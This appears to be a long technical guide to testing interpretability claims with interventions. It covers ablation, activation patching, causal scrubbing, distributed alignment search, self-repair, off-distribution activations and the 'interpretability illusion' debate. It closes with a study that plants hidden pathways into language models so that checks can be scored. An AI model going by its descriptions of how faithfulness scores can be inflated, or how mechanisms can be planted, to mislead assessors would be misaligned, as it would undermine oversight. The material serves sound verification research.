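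For the median component, spoofing caused almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. If a developer reports that zeroing four heads destroyed a behaviour, the assessor should ask for the result when the heads' outputs are replaced with values that disrupt the model less than zeros do.

Optimal ablation is a strict test of a claim that a component matters, because it replaces the component's output with the value that least harms the model's performance. But it is a lenient test of a claim that a circuit is sufficient, because the checker ablates everything outside the circuit using values tuned to help the circuit succeed.

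### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes its stand-in value from a second, contrasting run. Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour clean and the contrasting run corrupted. Suppose the clean sentence is "The nurse said that", with a logit difference of 3.0, and the corrupted sentence is "The carpenter said that", with a logit difference of -1.0. The checker runs the carpenter sentence, inserts the four heads' activations from the nurse sentence, and gets 2.2. The recovered share is

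(patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted) = (2.2 - (-1.0)) / (3.0 - (-1.0)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8.

A share of 0 would mean that the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 would mean that it completely restored the clean behaviour. A share of 0.8 is evidence of sufficiency, because it means the heads' activations are nearly enough to restore the preference for "she" for this pair of sentences.

To test necessity, the checker patches in the other direction, running the nurse sentence with the heads' activations from the carpenter sentence. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 1.0, the share lost is 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5. The two experiments can give different shares because the rest of the network is in a different state in each.

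*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists four combinations of input and target. The last column adds a description of what each combination tests.

| Input | Change | Expected result if the claim is right | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ablate the circuit | the behaviour disappears | necessity |
| Corrupted | restore clean activations in the circuit | the behaviour returns | sufficiency |
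| Clean | ablate everything outside the circuit | the behaviour survives | sufficiency |
| Corrupted | restore clean activations outside the circuit | the behaviour stays absent | necessity |

Of the two sufficiency tests, ablating the connections outside the circuit during a clean run is more demanding for a claim about specific connections. The signal can then travel only through the circuit. When the checker instead restores the circuit inside a corrupted run, the clean signal can still spread through connections outside it.

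A developer who wants to disable the heads needs evidence that they are necessary for the behaviour, but one who claims to have explained the behaviour also needs evidence that they are sufficient, because a component can be necessary without explaining much. For instance, ablating whatever lets the model recognise that a pronoun should come next would also remove "she", but that component wouldn't explain why the model chose that pronoun.

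### Two components that do the same job

A necessity test can reject a true claim. Suppose heads A and B can each carry the stereotype, and the model needs only one of them:

| Intervention on the clean run | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | |
| ablate A | 3.0 | none |
| ablate B | 3.0 | none |
| ablate A and B | -1.0 | -4.0 |

A checker who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither head matters. With a restoring patch, the checker would have found both, because inserting the clean activation of either head into a corrupted run brings the difference back to 3.0. Each head would then have a recovered share of 1, so recovered shares need not add up to 1.

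Testing pairs works in this example, but the number of combinations rises quickly. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. This matters most for the null result implied by "these four heads and no others carry the stereotype". Even if ablating each of the other heads singly has no effect, two of them could still carry the stereotype, with either one compensating when the other is ablated.

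### Testing an explanation

The tests so far show where something happens. A developer may also claim to know what a component computes, for example that the heads respond to an occupation's stereotype and to nothing else about the word.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turns such an explanation into a list of replacements that should not change the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct. If the heads respond only to the stereotype, the checker can replace their activations on "nurse" with their activations on "secretary". If the explanation gives no role to the other heads, the checker can replace their activations with ones from unrelated sentences. The checker makes all the permitted replacements together and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how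 another model classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

Causal scrubbing has good coverage because the checker can vary every detail that is irrelevant according to the explanation. However, a vague explanation permits few replacements, so it is unlikely to fail the check. The full method also treats each path from input to output separately, which Miller and colleagues call often intractable because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

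Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a complete algorithm and looks for where a network might store each of the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS because earlier methods assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons and searched the possible groupings by brute force. In DAS, a variable can be spread across many neurons.

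In one standard task, a network receives four items and has to determine whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value. The proposed algorithm compares the left pair, then the right pair, and then checks whether the two results are equal. For the input (A, A, B, C), the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no". In a second input, (D, E, F, F), the left pair does not match. If the algorithm runs on the first input but takes the value of its left-comparison variable from the second, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes "yes". If the network works the same way, replacing the part of its activation that encodes the left comparison with the corresponding part from the second input should also change its answer to "yes".

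This swap is an interchange intervention. Let h₁ and h₂ be the network's activations on the two inputs. An invertible function φ, the alignment map, rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and a selector D picks out the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable. The changed activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹[(I - D) φ(h₁) + D φ(h₂)],

so the network keeps its first activation except in the selected coordinates, which come from the second. If φ does nothing, this is ordinary patching of individual neurons. In the original method φ is a rotation, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

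The researcher trains φ by gradient descent, without changing the network, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of swaps on new input pairs after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and in the algorithm.

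A checker should report accuracy separately for pairs where the swap should change the answer, because an intervention that does nothing has perfect accuracy on the other pairs.

### Why interventions are the leading candidate

An intervention acts on the model that the developer wants to ship, and it can refute a claim that rests on correlation. For example, if a probe finds a stereotype in an activation, the checker can remove that information and see whether the model's choice of pronouns changes. If the pronouns stay the same, even after the checker has looked for redundant components, that is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses the stereotype.

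There is also a good argument that changing activations during a run is an independent check, in the sense of FAQ D.7, on a classifier trained on activations. The two techniques differ, and a flaw in the classifier's training would not normally make the model's answers change as predicted in response to the intervention.

Anthropic has used interventions in this way to check its attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder replaces parts of the original network. They then trace how it produces its answer to a given prompt. The resulting graph connects the input words, the active features and the possible next words. It also contains error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

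The graph therefore describes the replacement model, and somebody has to show that the findings carry over to the original, as with Pothon's readable copy of the source code. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They treated each graph as a source of hypotheses, which they tested and refined with perturbation experiments. For example, if a graph shows that one feature leads the model to its answer through another, suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the answer.

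Others can now run such tests with an open-source library. Its page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, describes a function that sets features to any chosen value and shows how the model's output changes. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended the work.

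Perturbation is a much better check on a graph than judging whether the graph looks plausible. To give credit for this check, an assessor would need to know what proportion of perturbations had the predicted effect, on prompts that nobody selected for their clear graphs, and the same proportion for random features of similar strength. The perturbations also use the transcoder's own features, so if the transcoder merges two concepts into one feature, neither the graph nor the experiment will separate them. If a mechanism runs through the error nodes, the checker has no feature to perturb.

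### When later layers compensate

The example with heads A and B is realistic. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as the sport a named athlete played. They measured two effects of each attention layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let the change propagate through the rest of the network.

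For most layers and prompts, the total effect was the smaller of the two, although one would expect it to be larger because ablating a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Later attention layers increased their contribution, and some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2.0 to the logit would reduce it by only 0.6.

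In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour for single attention heads, on general text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

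Self-repair happens partly because a language model rescales the sum of its components' outputs to a standard size before it scores the possible next words. Removing a head often makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this step accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average. Zero ablation can disturb the scale especially badly, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the scale fixed during the experiment.

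They also explain why this problem does less harm to circuit analysis than it seems to. To draw a circuit, a researcher only has to sort components into important and unimportant. A few components matter far more than the others, so they usually stand out even after the model has compensated for most of their loss. Borderline components may not stand out, and on some narrow tasks the model can compensate completely.

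How self-repair affects a check depends on the claim. If a developer disables four heads in the product, later layers will compensate in the product as well, so the assessor needs to know the total effect. If the developer claims only that the heads normally carry the stereotype, a small total effect does not refute the claim, and the assessor should measure the direct effect too.

### One circuit, many scores

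Kevin Wang and colleagues found the best-studied circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 uses for indirect object identification. They ablated everything outside the circuit and reported that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small, reasonable changes of method: ablating connections instead of whole components, using resampled activations instead of mean activations, or ablating at every position in the text instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

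Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. The result of the earlier patching example also depends on the formula. Its recovered share was 0.8, but dividing the patched value by the clean value, as the 87% figure does, gives 2.2 / 3.0, or 73%. With a pass mark of 75%, the example would pass under the first formula and fail under the second.

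The scores also varied widely across individual prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50% and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others, so an assessor should ask for the distribution as well as the mean.

Not all of this disagreement is error. Miller and colleagues show why with tiny networks compiled from known code, so that the correct circuit is also known. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each character. Resampling leaves that information intact, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection does not seem to matter. Zero ablation removes the information and shows that the connection is essential. Both results are correct because the two methods test different things. In GPT-2, zero ablation likewise tests for everything the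 model needs to give the right name, including whatever leads it to predict a name at all. Mean ablation leaves that last part intact, so it does not test for it.

The choice of stand-in is therefore part of the claim, and a developer who reports "87% faithful" without naming the stand-in has not said what the circuit is supposed to do. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, including Vig and colleagues' work on gender bias, and each used a different combination of methodological choices, so there was no common practice to assume. A checker is safest deriving the main method from the claim beforehand, then running several reasonable alternatives and reporting all the results.

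### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS has a deeper problem distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers alignment maps that can be any invertible function instead of a rotation. It proves that, under five assumptions, such a map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

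The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be counted, as texts can; that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart; that every layer has some activation that would produce each possible answer; that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm; and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these mostly reasonable for real models but acknowledge that some fail in certain cases. Roughly, if an activation identifies its input completely, an unrestricted map can itself compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, which the network was supposed to do, and then choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

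Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They tried to align Pythia language models with a simple algorithm for indirect object identification. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. In the matching task with four items, a small random network scored over 80%. With rotations, the variables were harder to find in the last layer, but this pattern disappeared with flexible maps. A claim about where a variable is stored can therefore also depend on the map.

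Sutter and colleagues qualify their own result in several ways. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. For one algorithm for the matching task, accuracy stayed at around 50% even with the flexible map, though they suspect that the map was not powerful enough. Rotations also gave more sensible results in the Pythia experiment, where their accuracy rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

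This last reply only partly supports the original form of DAS. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify why agreement with the model's own performance should favour rotations. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. If the network stores a concept in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, a restricted map will miss it, while a flexible map may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to believe that the concept is stored linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

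The checker can measure directly how well the search separates true claims from false ones by running it on a copy of the network with random weights, on an algorithm that the network is known not to use, and on names or occupations that were absent from training. If the random copy scores as well as the real model, even high accuracy is not evidence for the claim. A good result still does not single out one algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues showed that several different algorithms can align with the same network.

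### Finding and confirming with the same technique

An intervention's independence as a check depends on how the tool produced its claim. The table lists what the tool and the checker are likely to share.

| How the tool found the claim | Check by intervention | Likely common causes |
|---|---|---|
| training a probe | removing what the probe detected | example sentences; the idea that the concept is a single direction |
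| labelling a feature from texts | steering or ablating the feature | the learned dictionary |
| drawing an attribution graph | perturbing its features in the original model | the transcoder's features |
| training an alignment map | swaps on new input pairs | the map, the algorithm and the type of intervention |
| patching components one by one | patching the resulting circuit | the technique, and often the prompts, metric and stand-in value |

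If a researcher selects components because replacing them harms the score, then showing that replacing them harms the score is not an independent check. The second experiment largely repeats the selection rule, so any error in the method, such as a misleading replacement value or a missed redundant head, will affect both the selection and the check.

Miller and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on the compiled networks. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the full circuit when the correct answer was defined by zero ablation, but all three could recover it perfectly when the correct answer was defined by resampling. The networks were the same in both comparisons, so their success depended on whether the search and the correct answer used the same kind of ablation.

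A developer can make a second round of patching more demanding by using new sentences, a different metric and another stand-in value. These changes may expose a circuit that fits only the details of one experiment, and they take little enough effort that an assessor should expect them. But the technique is the same, so under FAQ D.7's standard the second round counts as testing the tool, and the developer must still give the assessor a different kind of check.

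## How interventions push a model outside its normal states

The condition of representative states is needed because an intervention can put a model into an off-distribution state, meaning a state it never reaches on ordinary text. An intervention replaces part of the model's internal state and leaves the rest unchanged. The new part may come from a different sentence than the rest, or it may be a zero or an average that doesn't come from any sentence.

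### The same problem with deleted words and pixels

Interventions on inputs have this problem too. Some attribution methods score each word of a text, or each pixel of an image, by how much deleting it changes the model's output. To test how much "nurse" matters in "The nurse said that", a researcher deletes it and runs the model on "The said that". If the model's preference for "she" as the next word falls, "nurse" may have been responsible, or the model may be reacting to a broken sentence unlike anything in its training data. Liu and Chen (2026) mention this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* as closely related to the problem with activations.

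A researcher could retrain the model on sentences with similar gaps to make them familiar, but the experiment would then be about a different model from the one in the product. An abnormal activation is also harder to spot than a broken sentence like "The said that", because nobody can tell by looking at the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation that they don't normally occur together.

### Ordinary numbers in an unusual combination

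Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) studied the problem inside networks in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They start with geometry. Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another lies at the top, at (0, r). A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

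√(r² + r²) = 1.41r.

Each number is within its normal range, but the pair lies well outside the disc, like a person with a basketball player's height and a toddler's weight. If we pick two points at random on the edge of the disc and combine them in this way, the result lies outside the disc half the time.

Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes in any number of dimensions, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes avoids this. In a box, each number can vary independently. The numbers in a real activation are usually correlated, so a checker who patches enough individual neurons between enough inputs will eventually leave the natural region. Replacing a whole activation avoids the problem at that point in the network, since the new activation comes from a real sentence, but it may still conflict with what the model has computed at other positions.

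They then measured three common interventions on language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Intervention | What happens to the activation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | the researcher adds the difference between the average activations of two groups | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over all layers |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | the autoencoder's approximate copy replaces it | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 |
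| Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many dimensions to swap | part of it comes from another input | a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama |

One measure was the straight-line distance between each changed activation and the natural activation it was supposed to match. Another was earth mover's distance, which treats the changed and natural activations as two clouds of points and measures how far, on average, the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. The baseline was the same distance between natural activations, and all three interventions exceeded it. Other measures included the distance to the nearest natural activation and an estimate of how densely natural activations occur nearby.

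Mean-difference patching and DAS often change the model's answers as intended even though they move activations away from natural ones, so a high success rate does not rule out this shift. Anyone who steers features by running the model on an autoencoder's reconstruction has already moved the activation before changing a feature. The feature change itself can also be large. Grant and colleagues point out that some of Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied feature values by up to 15.

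As Grant and colleagues say, none of this shows that the methods are invalid. An activation can be unusual in ways that don't affect the result.

### When an unusual state does no harm

Suppose the next layer uses two numbers only by adding them. The natural activation (3, 2) gives 5. If an intervention adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, the activation becomes (4, 1), which may never occur naturally, but the sum is still 5. In general, a layer with weights W gives

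W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

whenever Wv = 0. The changes v with this property form the null space of W. The same idea extends to everything after the intervention: a change lies in the behavioural null space if adding it to any of a chosen set of activations leaves the final output as it was.

Grant and colleagues also describe a less obvious harmless case. Suppose later layers depend only on whether a number b is positive or negative, and b is usually about 0.9 on one class of inputs and about 0.3 on another. A patch that sets b to 0.3 on an input of the first class creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output does not change.

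Even these changes can undermine a more detailed claim. In the addition example, the total stays the same, but the first number now contributes 4 instead of 3. An experiment in that state supports a claim about the sum, but not one about how much each neuron contributes to it.

### When the intervention switches on something else

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it can mislead the researcher about the model. For example, an intervention can switch on a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

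A small constructed circuit shows how this happens. It passes four numbers to three units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of them, or zero if the sum is negative. The circuit adds up the three outputs, and any positive total means class A. There are two natural activations for class A and two for class B. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5).

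| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2, natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 and B2, natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but it turns B1 into A only by switching on unit 3, which is never on for a natural input of either class. From the answers alone, it looks as if the researcher has found the direction that separates A from B.

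A possible safeguard is to move the changed activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations and test again. When Grant and colleagues do this, unit 3 goes silent and the circuit no longer outputs A. However, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between A1 and A2, and the circuit's total there is zero, so the circuit doesn't classify the average of its own two class A activations as class A. An average of natural activations can be a state that the model never reaches, which is a risk both for this safeguard and for any check that uses averages as stand-in values.

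An intervention can also appear to have no side effects because nobody tested the inputs that reveal them. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third answer, C, and a context value c that stands for the rest of the input. After the intervention on B1, A and B each score 0.25 and C scores c - 0.5. The network settles ties in favour of A. With c = 0.5, C scores 0 and the network answers A, as the researcher intended. With c = 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins. Without the intervention, C would have scored -0.1 in that context, so the intervention caused the unintended answer, but a test using only c = 0.5 would have missed it.

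They call this a dormant behavioural change. Nobody can find every such change, because that would require testing in all possible contexts. They recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null space and repeat the intervention in varied contexts. In the pronoun example, a checker who tests an edit only on sentences of the form "The nurse said that" should also try questions, longer passages and texts in which the nurse has a name.

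### Harm depends on the claim

Which divergences are harmless depends on the claim being checked, so no single list of them can hold for every purpose. Suppose a checker swaps one direction in the activations between "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", and the pronoun changes. If the developer claims only that the swap changes the pronoun, it doesn't matter whether the change came through a hidden pathway. If the developer claims that the model normally uses this direction to choose pronouns, a change that came through a hidden pathway doesn't support the claim. If the developer claims that the swap changes nothing except the pronoun, the main danger is dormant changes that appear only in other contexts.

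If the developer ships the intervention as part of the product, for instance by holding a feature at zero, the altered state becomes the product's normal state, and the developer can examine it directly by testing the edited model. Dormant changes are then a bigger problem than hidden pathways, because users will supply contexts that the developer did not test.

### Keeping changed activations close to natural ones

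Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS learns which part of an activation to swap. Ordinary DAS rewards a swap only for producing the predicted answer. The researchers added a second term, the counterfactual-latent loss, which also rewards the swap for producing a natural-looking activation.

To apply it, the researcher works out which values the proposed algorithm's variables should have after the swap, collects natural activations from inputs with the same values, and averages them. If h′ is the activation after the swap and h* is this average, the loss is

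L_CL = ½‖h′ - h*‖² - ½ cos(h′, h*).

It falls as the two activations get closer together and point in more similar directions. The search then minimises

L_total = ε L_CL + L_DAS,

where ε sets how much weight the researcher gives to looking natural compared with producing the right answer.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues then applied a modified version to an artificial task with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and sixteen dimensions of noise. This version acts only on the dimensions that the search identified as affecting the answer. The distance along those dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 when training on behaviour alone, and accuracy stayed above 99% in both cases.

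They also trained the search on one group of classes and tested it on another. The search transferred better when they trained it with the modified loss. Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence did worse on the new classes, and divergence accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy. This result is a practical reason to reduce divergence, but it comes from a small artificial task.

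The method makes interference from hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule it out. It reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and even a small departure from the natural activations can switch a unit on. The modified version has undergone only simple tests. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell which divergences are harmful for a given claim.

The loss has two further problems when used in an output check. The first is its target, h*, which is an average, and the circuit with three units showed that an average need not be natural. The researcher also uses the algorithm under test to choose which activations to average, so the proposed explanation determines both the intervention and its target. If that algorithm is wrong, the loss may pull the activation towards a meaningless target. The second problem is that the loss works by training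 the search, so it cannot help a checker who only ablates four heads.

### The argument over the "interpretability illusion"

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching activations from one input into another can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. This requires two directions in the activations. The first, called disconnected, differs between the two inputs but has no effect on anything later in the network. The second, called dormant, would affect the output if it varied, but it is the same for both inputs. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum does, because it transfers the difference from the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

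Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. For input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x.

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. We can run the network on input 1 and patch in the activation from input 5, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for input 5, even though the patch did not change unit 3. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores its input in units 1 and 2.

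Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the known circuit, some attention heads detect the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this to copy the other name. Between these two groups of heads is the layer 8 MLP, a block of neurons that earlier analysis had found made no significant contribution. Its 3,072 neurons affect the rest of the model only through 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its activation dimensions lie in the null space.

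They used DAS to find one direction in this layer that would make the model act as if the names were swapped. For comparison, they found another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A 0% reduction means the patch has no effect, and above 100% the wrong name usually has the higher logit.

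| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | -8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A patch along one direction of the MLP layer had a far larger effect than replacing the entire activation, which contains that direction. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect of its own also eliminated most of the patch's effect. We would expect both results if the patch works by creating a combination that does not occur naturally. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

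Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly object that good explanations can also fail the null-space test. In the copying network, unit 3 is the obviously correct direction, but it too has a part in the null space. When they remove that part and patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch keeps 20% of its effect.

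That figure depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing the null-space part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened version. If we first rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and nothing is lost. But the test still does not distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect with the shortened vector, more than the correct one does, and both keep all of their effect after rescaling. So the objection holds for this network, though for a slightly different reason.

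Makelov and colleagues point out that the roles in the copying network are artificial. If we describe its three hidden units with different axes, the misleading direction becomes the correct one and the other two become the disconnected and dormant pair. They argue that this redescription is unconvincing in GPT-2, where the new axes would have to mix neurons in the MLP layer with activations elsewhere in the model. They also offer another description of the effect, in which a component contains two representations of the same thing that normally cancel and the patch changes only one. They think it unlikely that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs as part of the model's normal computation.

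Wu and colleagues are less puzzled, because activations vary with the input in many directions and there is no reason for that variation to avoid the null space of the next layer. A genuine representation can therefore have a large null-space part, and we learn something about the network when we find one.

They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped 4.2% of the answers on a task that the model gets right more than 90% of the time, and they regard that result as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, even though the answer is the same and the names were almost equally likely before the patch.

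That example is far from the actual experiment, where the average logit difference was about 3.5. At that difference, a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently provides half the effect matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Both measures are useful, and if the logits change a lot but almost no answers flip, an assessor should not accept the claim that the direction controls the answer.

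Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest on a second experiment, about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other sentence's answer, and that nothing shows it would work for other facts. Whichever side of the argument one takes, a check on a learned direction needs examples that were not used to train it.

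The two groups agree on more than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, the direction in the MLP layer again flipped about 4% of the answers and the one in the residual stream about 70%. They traced most of the information to the attention heads of layer 8. So neither group believes that the model stores the position of the names in the MLP layer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

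Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, and that gradient descent can find such a patch in a real model. Wu and colleagues showed that having a null-space part does not by itself discredit a direction. Neither paper shows how often researchers are misled in practice. Liu and Chen later found little sign of the problem in most standard interventions on unmodified models, but their test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

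### Large changes bring interactions with them

Even when both activations are natural, the size of the change affects what a patch measures. Liu and Chen cite Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who showed that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

A small made-up model shows why distance matters. Its output is 2a + b + ab, where a and b are the activations of two components. Both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Inserting the clean value of a into the corrupted run raises the output by 2. Replacing a in the clean run with its corrupted value lowers the output from 4 to 1, a change of 3. The extra 1 comes from the term ab, so it can't be attributed to either component alone.

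If the clean values are 2 instead of 1, the same two patches change the output by 4 and by 8. The interaction grows from 1 to 4, while the effect of a alone only doubles. The interaction now accounts for half of the larger change, up from a third.

This is a reason to choose inputs that differ only in what the claim is about, such as "nurse" and "carpenter" in the same sentence. It also helps to patch in both directions and to report how far apart the activations were. When steering, the checker can try several strengths. If an effect is steady at small strengths but changes abruptly at a large one, something other than the claimed mechanism may be producing the effect at that strength.

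### "Can control" and "does use"

Passing an intervention test is stronger evidence for "this can control the output" than for "the model uses this". To show control, a developer needs only the experiment's result, on inputs and at strengths like those for which they claim control. To show use, they must also assume that the model produces its ordinary answers in the same way, which is less certain when the intervention puts the model in an off-distribution state. For example, Anthropic's researchers showed that the "gender bias awareness" feature can influence pronouns by steering it far beyond its usual maximum, but this doesn't establish that it influences them at the strengths ordinary text produces.

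Keeping interventions close to natural states does not fully solve the problem either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for the researchers to test every group of neurons. They tested two different algorithms as explanations of the network, and both passed the swap test perfectly, each in more than one place. The researchers note that this may be acceptable to someone who only wants to use an explanation to predict or manipulate a network. A developer who tells an assessor how a model works is claiming more than that the explanation is useful for those purposes.

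To meet the representative-states condition, the checker should therefore compare the changed activations with natural ones and report the difference next to the natural baseline. For a claim about a single direction, the checker should also patch the whole component, since an explanation is needed if patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the component that contains it. If the activations are far from natural ones and nobody can show that the difference doesn't affect the claim, the assessor can still accept that the intervention controls the model's behavior in the contexts tested. That finding does not justify cancelling tests on the grounds that the four heads are how the model chooses its pronouns.

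## Telling whether an intervention worked for the wrong reason

Suppose a checker runs a model on "The man said that" but replaces the activations of four attention heads with their activations from "The nurse said that". The model switches from "he" to "she", as the developer predicted. The patch may have worked through the model's usual way of choosing pronouns, or it may have switched on a hidden pathway that also favours "she". The second case is a wrong-mechanism success, but the model gives the same answer in both cases.

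In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successes are genuine, so it is hard to measure how well a test identifies them. Liu and Chen addressed this in a September 2026 preprint by building hidden pathways into real language models, so that they knew the right answer for every intervention.

### Planting a pathway

They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

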